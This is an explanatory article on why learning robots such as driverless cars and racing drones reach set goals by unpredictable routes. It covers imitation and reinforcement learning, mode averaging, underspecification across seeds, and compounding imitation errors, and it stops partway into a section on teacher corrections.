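# Robots That Learn: Fixed Goals, Unpredictable Behaviour, and How Such Machines Are Verified and Certified

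## What is predictable about a learning robot and what is not

A learning robot is a robot whose behaviour comes at least partly from training, on recorded data or through practice, rather than entirely from rules written by programmers. Driverless cars and drones are the best-known examples. People give the robot a goal, such as taking a passenger to an address or flying through a set of gates in order, but do not specify its movements. Those depend on what its cameras and other sensors pick up along the way, so a person who knows the goal may still be unable to say whether the car will change lanes before the next junction, or on which side the drone will pass a tree.

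How much a learning robot's unpredictability matters depends on the person. A passenger in a self-driving car mostly wants to know whether it will arrive, while a cyclist alongside wants to know what it will do in the next two seconds.

### Written rules and trained policies

Every robot that acts without a person at the controls runs the same loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software processes the readings, motors or rotors act, and the changed surroundings produce new readings. The function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next is called its policy.

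In a rule-following controller, programmers write the policy. A drone's height control might be a single line of code that adds thrust in proportion to how far the drone is below its set height. Anyone with that rule and a height reading can work out the response on paper. In a trained controller, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little to raise or lower one quantity, the objective. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded actions of people or other controllers, and the objective is typically the copying error. In reinforcement learning, the robot practises by trial and error, often in simulation, and the objective is a reward, such as points for every gate passed. The objective stands in for the goal people have in mind but can differ from it,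 which is one reason to doubt that the goal is as fixed as it looks.

Designers deliberately give some robots the freedom to choose a route, and this does not require learning. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looks to civilian robots for lessons about weapons, contrasts two kinds of navigation algorithm. A directive algorithm specifies both the destination and the route. A more adaptable one receives the destination, perhaps with a map, and computes the route from sensor data as it goes. Programmers can write the adaptable kind by hand. According to the ICRC, a trained system's outputs are much harder to predict than those of a system built from explicit rules, because neither the developer nor the user knows what the trained system has learned.

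A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of a task. Two drone flights through the same gates will have at least slightly different trajectories, because the air moves and the drone never starts from exactly the same spot.

In most civilian systems, training stops before the robot goes into use. The model is then frozen, meaning that its parameters stay the same until the maker installs a new version. With online learning, the parameters keep changing in service as the robot meets new situations, and the ICRC reports that merging training and use in this way leads to more errors and failures. A frozen model stays as it was when engineers tested it, but its surroundings change, so makers state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, they might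 be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, without snow. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within these conditions. Every forecast about a robot depends on such conditions, whether or not they are stated. When the situations in use differ from those in training (a distribution shift), the robot's past performance is a weaker guide to how it will behave.

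### Earlier statements of the idea

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication that has since been withdrawn, distinguished automated aircraft from autonomous ones. An automated system follows a predefined set of rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system can understand higher-level intent, perceive its surroundings and choose among several courses of action. According to the definition, its "overall activity" will be predictable, though "individual actions may not be". The definition was strict, and the Ministry of Defence warned that manufacturers often apply the word "autonomous" to aircraft that the British military would call automated. The remark about overall activity is part of a definition and not a finding from trials, so whether a particular learned aircraft has a predictable overall activity remains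 to be shown.

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a UNESCO advisory body, made a different distinction in a report it adopted in September 2017, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. Finney (2019), a physicist who had served on the commission as a deputy, writes that it separates deterministic robots, which run on algorithms whose actions people can predict, from cognitive robots, which learn from experience, from human teachers and potentially on their own. Programmers cannot predict a cognitive robot's decisions and can only estimate them statistically. Finney adds that the robot's behaviour outside the environments it was trained in is essentially "random" and could be catastrophic.

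The distinction is useful in law, where it bears on who is responsible for what a robot does, but it describes the machinery less well. A frozen neural network is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, but the programmer has no way to foresee that output without running the network. A statistical estimate is also a prediction, and sometimes a very good one.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an earlier essay, uses chess to explain how someone can predict an outcome well without being able to predict any of the steps leading to it. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, could not foresee the moves of the champion Garry Kasparov. In a given position, he would have guessed the same next move whether the player was Kasparov or a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is the stronger player therefore changes only the forecast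 of the result, by putting more probability on the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov wins.

A drive to the airport with a local friend works the same way. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but expects to arrive, and would be just as confident if the trip had started in another district. According to Yudkowsky, this confidence depends on the friend wanting the visitor to catch the flight, planning well enough, and knowing the city. A learned robot can fail to meet each of these conditions. Its objective may differ from the passenger's goal, its policy may be poor, or the streets may be unlike those it was trained on.

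One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* commented that the observation is unremarkable, because any thermostat behaves this way. If it is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable indefinitely, but when the heating will switch on is not, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The comparison makes the behaviour less mysterious and strengthens the point for robots. A controller with feedback varies its actions to keep the result steady. A drone that made identical movements in every gust would miss the gate. A dependable result in surroundings that nobody controls therefore comes with some uncertainty about the steps.

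The same commenter noted that the comparison is limited, because we know exactly how a thermostat works but almost nothing about Kasparov's method. We have only his record of wins. Learned policies are closer to Kasparov in this respect. Engineers can inspect every parameter, but they are confident that the robot will reach its destination mostly because they have watched it do so.

### Reliability, process and outcome

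"Unpredictable" covers several complaints, which the ICRC distinguishes. Reliability is a measure of how often a system fails. Predictability is knowledge of what the system will do in a particular circumstance. In the broad sense, this means knowing the outcome that will result, which can be called outcome predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, which can be called process predictability.

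The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine as an example. A mine can be highly reliable, in that it always detonates under a certain weight, so its process is about as predictable as possible. But its outcome is highly unpredictable, because nobody who lays a mine knows who will step on it or when. A good delivery drone is nearly the reverse, because people can forecast its outcome but not its process.

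For policies that come from reinforcement learning, the ICRC illustrates this reverse case with a drop of water that lands on top of a mountain of unknown shape. Gravity will take the drop to the lake below, but nobody can predict its route or arrival time, or retrace its path afterwards. The ICRC's report overstates the point when it calls the way such a system learns and then performs its task "entirely unpredictable". Engineers can run a frozen policy ten thousand times in simulation and count how often it does each thing, although they can't be sure that those counts will match what the robot does on a real street.

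"Outcome" means different things to the ICRC and to Yudkowsky's visitor. The ICRC includes the effects of switching the machine on, and therefore harm to people who have nothing to do with the task. For the visitor, the outcome is arriving at the airport. If a car always reaches the address but nobody can predict whose path it will cut across, its outcome is predictable in the visitor's sense but not in the ICRC's.

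According to the ICRC, these properties depend not only on the robot but also on its environment, its interaction with that environment and the complexity of its task. Airspace is simpler than a street, which is one reason predictable autopilots are much easier to achieve than predictable driverless cars. Even hand-written software becomes hard to predict in a varied enough environment. Limiting the robot's task, area or period of operation narrows the range of possible events.

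### Motion that matches an expectation

Under a formal definition used in robotics, motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) introduced this definition for robots that work beside people in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give the full mathematics in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*.

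Let ξ be a trajectory from a start S to a goal G. (In these papers a trajectory is just the robot's configuration at each moment, without the actions.) The observer knows G and expects the robot to get there efficiently. A cost function C expresses what counts as efficient; if the observer expects a hand to go straight to a cup, C might be the length of the path. The expected trajectory is then the cheapest one:

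I(G) = the ξ from S to G that minimises C[ξ]

and any actual trajectory receives a score between 0 and 1:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

A cost of 0 gives a score of 1, a cost of 1 gives about 0.37, and a cost of 3 gives about 0.05.

Predictability in this sense differs from legibility, which is how easily an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion so far. If a green and a red object stand close together, a robot hand that reaches straight for the green one moves predictably, but for much of the way it could be heading for either. Swinging wide of the red object would reveal the target earlier but be less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa confirmed in experiments with novice users that the two properties can conflict. Some departure from the expected path often helped people infer the robot's goal, but beyond a certain point it confused them and lowered their confidence.

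Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it is difficult to find the C that each observer has in mind. An engineer who has watched five hundred flights and a passer-by who has watched none will expect different things, so a flight that is routine to the engineer can startle the passer-by.

### A drone with two ways round

A small invented case shows how far the two kinds of predictability can diverge. A drone reaches its target in 98% of flights. On the way it must go round an obstacle, and it passes on the left in half of all flights and on the right in the other half. The standard measure of uncertainty about an event with two possible results, one of which has probability p, is the entropy

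H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the outcome and for the side this gives

H(0.98) = 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644 ≈ 0.14 bits

H(0.5) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit

So an observer is about seven times as uncertain about which side the drone will pass on as about whether it will arrive. The gap widens with the length of the route. With ten such obstacles in a row and an independent even split at each, there are 1,024 possible combinations of sides, which amounts to 10 bits of uncertainty. If the drone still arrives in 98% of flights, the uncertainty about its arrival remains 0.14 bits.

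The 98% figure is of almost no use to a person standing two metres to the left of the single obstacle. In a hundred flights, about fifty will pass on the left, and moving to the right does not help because about fifty will pass there too. If the drone always went right, with the same 98% success and the same 0.14 bits, the person could stay out of its way by standing on the left, though a customer waiting for a parcel would not notice any difference between the two drones.

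Under the formal definition, mirror-image routes have the same cost and so get the same score, which leaves the observer no single lowest-cost trajectory to expect. A path with a high score is a sensible one for the goal, but an observer may not have been able to predict it. Dragan and Srinivasa also use the cost to model the probability that the observer assigns to a trajectory, which is proportional to exp(−C[ξ]). Two routes of equal cost then have a probability of one half each, and the uncertainty is again one full bit. If the left route has a cost 2 units higher than the right one, the observer expects the right route in about 88% of flights and the uncertainty falls to about 0.53 bits.

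### Unpredictable, but not random, unsafe or inexplicable

The one bit of uncertainty about the side reflects what the observer does not know, and the drone need not be choosing at random. With a frozen, deterministic policy, the even split comes from small differences in starting position, wind and camera image. An engineer who had the policy and the exact sensor readings could run the network and name the side. Some policies also include a deliberate random draw, in which case the engineer would need the drawn number too. Partial knowledge removes some of the uncertainty. If a breeze from the left means that the drone passes on the right nine times in ten, an observer who has felt the breeze has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left. In practice, however, the sensor readings do not exist until the drone is in the air.

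Safety depends on whether any plausible trajectory would hurt someone, and one can sometimes establish this without knowing which trajectory will occur. If a fence keeps everyone ten metres away from the obstacle, it makes no difference to them which side the drone takes. Nor does low uncertainty alone make a robot safe. A drone that reached its target in only 2% of flights would also have an uncertainty of 0.14 bits, and the landmine is dangerous even though its process is entirely predictable.

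*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats predictability and understandability as two requirements. A system should do what people expect, and do it for reasons they can understand. It can meet one requirement without meeting the other. After a flight, engineers who kept the sensor log and the frozen policy can replay the drone's decision, change the wind or the image slightly, and find out what made it go left. This makes the behaviour of a robot with a recorder easier to explain than that of the drop of water. Turning such findings into a reason that a person would recognise is harder, and the ICRC considers that in many cases the user of a machine-learning system cannot know how it reached its output.

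Human drivers and pilots are also unpredictable in detail. The visitor in the friend's car could not have predicted a single turn, and nobody asks a taxi driver to list lane changes in advance. But people on the street have watched human drivers all their lives, and most have a fair idea of what a driver who slows down near a crossing is about to do. In the terms of Dragan and colleagues, they already have a usable cost function for human driving. They may have none for a newly trained policy, even if it reaches the address more often than the taxi driver does.

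## How training produces different behaviour from the same goal

Before training a robot, engineers choose its objective, the layout of its neural network, and the data or simulator it will learn from. Training then sets the network's parameters, which determine the robot's every movement. Usually many different sets of parameter values would satisfy the objective about equally well, and training produces one of them.

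### Copying demonstrations

Imitation learning starts with recordings that pair an observation o (what the sensors registered) with the action a that the demonstrator took next. In the simplest version, the network returns one action for each observation, and training looks for the parameters θ that make the average squared error as small as possible. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, write this objective as

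minimise over θ: E ‖π_θ(o) − a‖²

where π_θ(o) is the policy's action and E is the average over all recorded pairs. If a driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees and the network returns 7, that pair has an error of 9.

The engineers fix the recordings, the network's layout and the measure of error. That measure does not include the goal, so copying a demonstrator's habit lowers the error just as copying a skill does. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, encountered this problem when training a small robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. In the demonstrations, the operator stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. One of the four types of policy in the study, trained on these recordings, left the arm motionless in 106 of 110 attempts. Cowling then cut the idle opening from the recordings and retrained the same type of policy, and the arm failed to start in only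 15 of 150 attempts. Two other types of policy trained on the uncut recordings started every time, and Cowling cannot fully explain the difference.

### Why the average of two good routes is a crash

The drone that can pass an obstacle on either side exposes a more basic weakness of squared error. Suppose that half of the demonstrators pass 2 metres to the left of the obstacle's centre and half pass 2 metres to the right, all from the same starting point and with the same camera image. Let x be the sideways position that the policy returns, with left negative. Its average error is

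½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

which is smallest at x = 0, in the middle of the obstacle. The crash has an error of 4, while passing on the right, as half of the demonstrators did, has an error of 8. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) calls this mode averaging (a mode is one of several distinct ways of doing a task) and describes the resulting behaviour as suboptimal or unsafe.

Real recordings seldom contain such an exact tie. If the demonstrators who went left had started slightly to the left, the network could use that offset to distinguish the two cases. The problem arises when people act differently in situations that produce the same sensor readings.

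### Drawing an action at random

A policy can avoid the average by representing a range of actions and sampling one of them. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. Training adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to estimate that noise. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step until a usable sequence remains.

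Flow matching, a close relative, has a simpler formula. Training draws a noise value z and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with a recorded action:

I_t = t·a + (1 − t)·z

The network b_θ sees the mixture and the observation, and learns the direction from the noise to the action:

minimise over θ: E ‖b_θ(I_t, t, o) − (a − z)‖²

When the policy runs, it samples a new z and follows the estimated direction in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. Pan and colleagues use nine steps.

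This is still a squared error, and the network still learns an average. But it averages only over the demonstrations that could have produced the half-formed action in front of it. In the obstacle example, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the probability that a mixture at position x came from a demonstrator who went right is

1 / (1 + exp(−4tx / (1 − t)²))

Halfway through, at t = 0.5, a mixture half a metre to the right of centre has a 98% chance of having come from an action to the right. The average action for such mixtures is 1.93 metres to the right, so the next steps move towards that point. If the network has learned the direction perfectly and the steps are small, every positive z ends 2 metres to the right, every negative z ends 2 metres to the left, and only a z of exactly zero leads into the obstacle.

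The policy must also keep to the side it picks. If it picked again at every moment, the drone would waver in front of the obstacle. Chi and colleagues therefore have the policy generate a sequence of actions and carry out part of it before generating a new one. When their robot pushed a T-shaped block, it sometimes went round the block to the left and sometimes to the right, but kept to one side within each run.

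Later measurements by Pan and colleagues complicate this account. They compared policies that sample actions with policies that return one action, using the same network layouts for both, on 28 common benchmarks. Sampling helped by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. They then replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the policies had learned two separate routes, averaging should have made them fail. But success fell only from 97% to 95% on the T-block task, and from 80% to 76% on the harder task of hanging up a tool. When the block was in a symmetrical position, where left and right are equivalent, every sample went to the same side.

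*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary diffusion policies suppress some of the ways people demonstrated of doing a task. Its remedy restored an even split between the two hands in two real tasks, but success fell from 75% to 60% in one and from 100% to 90% in the other. So sampling allows variety, but how much of the demonstrators' variety survives depends on training. *MARS Policy* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps randomness where several routes are open and reduces it elsewhere.

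### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning there is no recorded action to copy. The objective, in the form that Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, use, is the expected sum of future rewards:

maximise J(π) = E [ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. During practice the policy varies its actions, and the training procedure raises the probability of those that led to more reward than usual.

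Training determines how the robot does a task, even though the designer fixes the reward, γ and the simulator. Yin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with one reward formula for all its tasks. The formula rewarded finishing the task, bringing the object closer to its goal and keeping the gripper near the object, and it penalised abrupt actions and unsafe or physically impossible states. To fit a drawer into a cabinet, the trained policy flipped the drawer over repeatedly and then pushed it in, without ever gripping it firmly. To fit a table leg, the policy picked the leg up, pressed it against the table to get a better grip and then twisted it into its hole. Nobody had demonstrated either method or written it into the reward.

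Reward also removes the averaging problem at the obstacle, because it depends on what the drone does, and a crash scores badly. But it doesn't determine which side the drone should take if a pass on either side earns the same total R. A policy that goes left with probability p then earns an average of pR + (1 − p)R = R, whatever p is, so always going left, always going right and tossing a coin are equally good. Which of these the drone learns can depend on luck in early practice. If a few early passes on the left happen to go well, the drone becomes more likely to go left, so it practises that side more and improves there.

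### Models that drive cars

The driving models of 2025 and 2026 combine these ingredients on a large scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two encoders, networks that turn raw input into a compact internal form. One combines the car's sensor readings. The other is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which Waymo built with Google's Gemini and adapted to driving data. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and produces maps, trajectories for the car and signals for checking those trajectories.

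According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo trains the model in its commercial fleet end to end, as Tesla does. Errors in the final output lead to corrections in every part of the network, so training also determines most of what the encoders pass to the decoder. Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* show that Waymo first trains this kind of model to copy expert drivers from a large body of recordings. Waymo then trains it on preferences between possible behaviours, because the first objective is incomplete or wrongly specified.

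A vision-language-action model turns images and text into movements. Several such models, including π0 for robot arms, generate the movements by flow matching or diffusion, as *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) notes. NVIDIA's Alpamayo does the same for cars, and NVIDIA has released the code that runs it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into acceleration and curvature values, which give the car's future path.

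Each part has its own objective. The action expert learns by flow matching on recorded driving. The part that writes the explanation learns from reference explanations y₁, y₂, … by cross-entropy,

minimise over θ: − Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | the input and the earlier words)

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the next word of the reference. A later version, Alpamayo 1.5, adds reinforcement learning to bring the explanation and the driving into line, according to *VLADriveBench* (2026). By default the model returns a single trajectory, as *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found in the released code. Anyone watching the output therefore sees one draw and not the range it came from.

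NVIDIA's engineers chose the recordings, the reference explanations and both formulas, but training determined how early the model brakes for a bus pulling out and how much room it leaves a cyclist.

### Many policies with the same score

Engineers normally judge a trained model on held-out data, which resemble the training data but were not used in training. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on such data, just as the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions. Those models may still behave very differently in other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that machine learning often has this problem.

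Suppose a drone is trained on a course where every gate is orange and square. One policy might learn to rely on the colour and another on the shape, and both would pass every gate. Testers could not tell the two policies apart by flying the same course again, but they could by changing one gate to blue.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The seed can determine the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. After confirming that the resulting models did equally well on held-out data, the researchers ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Some split the results by group, some used data from different conditions, and some altered one feature of an input to see whether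 the output changed when it should not. The models differed on such tests in every application they tested, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

In these experiments, models from the same training process failed in different ways. A mismatch between training and use should, on its own, have made them fail in the same way, so part of the cause was that training had not fully determined their behaviour. None of the case studies involved a robot.

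Reinforcement learning researchers had already found a similar problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings except for the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as though they had come from different algorithms. The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this p-value may not be typical. The choice of software also mattered, as three implementations of the same algorithm, with the same robot and network size, reached average final rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205.

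Measurements of robot policies in 2026 gave more mixed results. Cowling trained four copies of a policy called SmolVLA on the same 50 demonstrations, with different seeds, and tested each on the same ten arrangements of the balls. They succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times. With 200 demonstrations, the four copies failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts. Cowling found no clear effect of the seed for two other types of policy, ACT and π0.5, but with only ten attempts per copy, the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

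Success rates averaged over many tasks vary less between training runs. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained policies for simulated kitchen tasks with three seeds each. Average success ranged from 28.2% to 32.3% in the group that varied most, and from 24.4% to 24.8% in the group that varied least. *WorldToken* (2026) compared two training runs for each of 25 configurations. The two success rates typically differed by less than 2% of their mean, but by 25% in the worst case.

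These figures concern outcome predictability. Two policies that each succeed in 30% of attempts may succeed in different attempts or use different movements. Cowling's recordings show differences that are hard to infer from a success rate. Copies from different seeds aimed their first grasp about equally well, but differed mainly in whether the arm started at all and whether it recovered after a miss.

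### One frozen model, run twice

A frozen policy that samples its actions is sure to repeat a movement only if both the sensor readings and the random noise used in sampling are the same. *VLADriveBench* fixed Alpamayo's random seed and fed the model's own explanation back to it, and the model returned the same trajectory. On a road, the noise would normally be different each time.

Timing is another source of variation. Large policies produce actions in batches, and the robot may have to wait while the computer works out the next batch. On the same graphics card, Cowling measured a pause of about 0.01 seconds for ACT and 0.17 seconds for π0.5. Cowling did not test whether the pauses affected success on a table-top task. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 1.7 metres in 0.17 seconds, so if the delay varies, the drone takes its next camera image from a different place.

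A computer can get slightly different results from the same sum if it adds the numbers in a different order, because it keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, and the order of addition can depend on how much other work the processor has, as *DiFR* (2025) explains for language models. Software that always adds in the same order removes most of this variation as long as the hardware stays the same.

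Such tiny differences can also matter during training. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that a popular robot simulator does not reproduce runs exactly even with a fixed seed, because changes in the last digits spread over thousands of simulated robots. In experiments on language models, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that rounding differences alone could change the course of reinforcement learning, although five repeats with an identical set-up matched to the last bit. A team that repeats someone else's robot training with the same seed on a different machine may therefore get a different policy.

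Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop on civilian drones, warn that deep learning models "may produce different outputs for identical inputs" and that this breaks existing ways of verifying them. The warning is fair for many systems in service, but engineers can fix the seed and the order of arithmetic, and little variation then remains in simulation. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) replayed runs of ten frozen policies without changing anything and got a different result in 1 of 478 cases. *WorldToken* ran 50 frozen policies three times each with identical seeds. The success rate typically varied by 1.4 percentage points between runs, and never by more than 4.1.

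On a real robot the variation is much larger. Cowling tested twelve trained models twice on the same ten arrangements, and 40 of the 120 results changed from success to failure or the reverse. If each attempt had been an independent draw at the model's average success rate, about 44 would have changed, so a previous result on the same arrangement was only a weak guide to the next. The policies in the main repeat tests were of types that use random sampling, and the operator put the balls back by hand in varying light, so the experiment cannot separate the policy's own randomness from small changes on the table.

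### Racing drones

The rules of drone racing set the order of the gates but not how a drone flies between them. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, raced three human champions on a seven-gate track with a 75-metre lap. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained Swift's control policy in simulation, rewarding it for making progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. They then refined the simulation with data from real flights.

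Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest race time. It took tighter turns than the human pilots and found the shortest line round the track. It also turned to face the next gate later than they did, even though the reward favoured keeping the gate in view. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it had learned to fly some manoeuvres using other cues, such as readings from its motion sensors. The designers rewarded both speed and visibility, and Swift learned through training when to give up one for the other.

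Although Swift flew in a new style, its lap times were faster on average than the human pilots' and varied less. The humans' times varied more because they decided lap by lap how hard to push. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time even when it had a safe lead. It lost ten races, four because it collided with the other drone, four because it hit a gate and two because it was slower.

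In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a contest in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and then a knockout tournament against human champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps of eleven gates and a top speed of 28.23 metres per second. The drone had one camera and no outside help with its position. The results list no finishing time for either side in the final.

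The team trained six networks for this track. All six had the same penalty for crashing, but the team varied the weights of other rewards, the range of simulated drones the networks practised on and other training settings. In real flights, the fastest network's best time was about 16 seconds and the slowest network's was about 23. The slowest was also the most reliable, completing 38 of its 43 flights. The network that won the time trial completed 5 of 7, and both crashes happened when the acceleration exceeded what the drone's sensor could measure. The goal of flying two laps as fast as possible does not specify how much risk to take, and the engineers settled that partly by training several networks and picking one.

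Simulation predicted the six networks' real completion times closely. It predicted their crash rates less well because it did not reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. In a separate race, four autonomous drones flew at once. The Delft drone, which could not detect other drones, took off first, caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and finished third. Later in 2025, *On Your Own*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, also described professional-level racing in arenas without external tracking equipment.

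### A simulated dogfight

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 produced a manoeuvre that surprised professionals. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had eight teams build software to fly simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The company Heron Systems trained the winning agent by reinforcement learning. On 20 August, the agent beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, as Host (2020) reported for Janes.

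The agent often flew straight at its opponent and fired as they closed. Human pilots pointed out that this would break the safety rules for training fights, according to Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, told the outlet that the agent put equal weight on damaging the opponent and on limiting its own risk, so it would take a 51% chance of a kill. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the other 49% are losses, such an attack is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, just above zero. If a loss counts ten times as much, it is worth 0.51 − 4.9 = −4.39. The agent's boldness therefore came partly from a weighting that people had chosen, and Bell said that Heron could make the agent more cautious by giving its own safety more weight.

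The simulation kept the agent within the turns and forces that a real F-16 could withstand, but it also gave the agent perfect information about the fight, while the human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset. Dan Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, noted "some peculiar behaviours in the engagement". According to Verdict, he told reporters that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered. Five wins in one simulator cannot rule this out, because an agent could also have won by exploiting a fault in the simulation.

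## Unfamiliar situations, accumulating errors and other road users

Training covers only a limited range of situations. A car that learned from recordings of dry city streets may encounter snow, a lane that roadworks have moved, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Its neural network still returns an action, because it turns any camera image into numbers. But nothing in the training data determined what that action should be, and a good score on familiar images is weak evidence that the action will be right.

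Distribution shift of this kind also affects image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. A classifier's mistakes don't affect which picture it receives next, but a robot's actions change its own inputs. If a car steers a little too far to the right, its next camera image shows the road from further right. A few such errors can take the car to positions that no demonstrator ever recorded, so a robot can cause its own distribution shift even on a familiar road in familiar weather.

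### Driving off a familiar road

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives an example from a driving video game, in which a policy that had learned to copy a person's steering from the screen images soon drove off the road.

The policy predicted the driver's steering well on images that the driver's own steering produced. But a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained hardly any images from the edge. One small error moved the car towards the edge, where the images were less familiar and the next error was more likely. The failure did not have the usual causes. A linear formula was enough to predict the driver's steering, so the task was not too complex for the policy. The error on held-out images was close to the error on the training images, so the policy had not overfitted. A much larger set of recordings did not solve the problem either.

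This problem has existed since the first learned driving systems. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau published work on a neural network that steered a real vehicle from camera images. He dealt with the problem partly by generating synthetic training examples.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage these errors can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. For a car, the penalty might be 1 for every step it spends off the road. In the situations the demonstrator meets, the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's with probability ε₁ at the first step, ε₂ at the second, and so on. These probabilities average to the error rate ε, so they add up to Tε.

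Until its first mistake, the robot has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so these probabilities still apply to it. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that, the recordings give no information about what the policy will do. In the worst case, step t and every later step cost 1 each, which makes T − t + 1 in total. The expected extra cost is then at most

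Σ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T · Tε = T²ε

because T − t + 1 is never more than T.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 lost steps. If the robot recovers immediately from each mistake and keeps making mistakes at the same rate, it loses only the steps on which the mistakes happen, and the expected loss is Tε = 0.1 steps.

The loss reaches 10 only if the mistakes come early. For example, a policy might err on the first step with probability 0.1 and never err after that while it stays on the demonstrator's path. Its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001, but it loses all 100 steps in one run out of ten. If the risk of error is instead 0.001 at every step, the worst-case loss is about 5.

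*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for the cases in between. Let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The expected extra loss is then at most uTε, provided that ε is the error rate in the situations that the robot itself gets into. If u is five steps, the limit in the example is 0.5. For a car in a wide, empty lane u is small, but on a mountain road without a barrier it can be as large as the number of steps left.

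If T counts every step of a long drive, the T²ε limit soon stops being useful. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes. With ε = 0.001, the limit then exceeds the total number of steps and so rules nothing out. Bagnell therefore advises treating T as how long one mistake can keep having effects, rather than the length of the whole task. If a car always gets back to the middle of its lane within three seconds, T is 30 however long the journey lasts.

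### Corrections from a teacher

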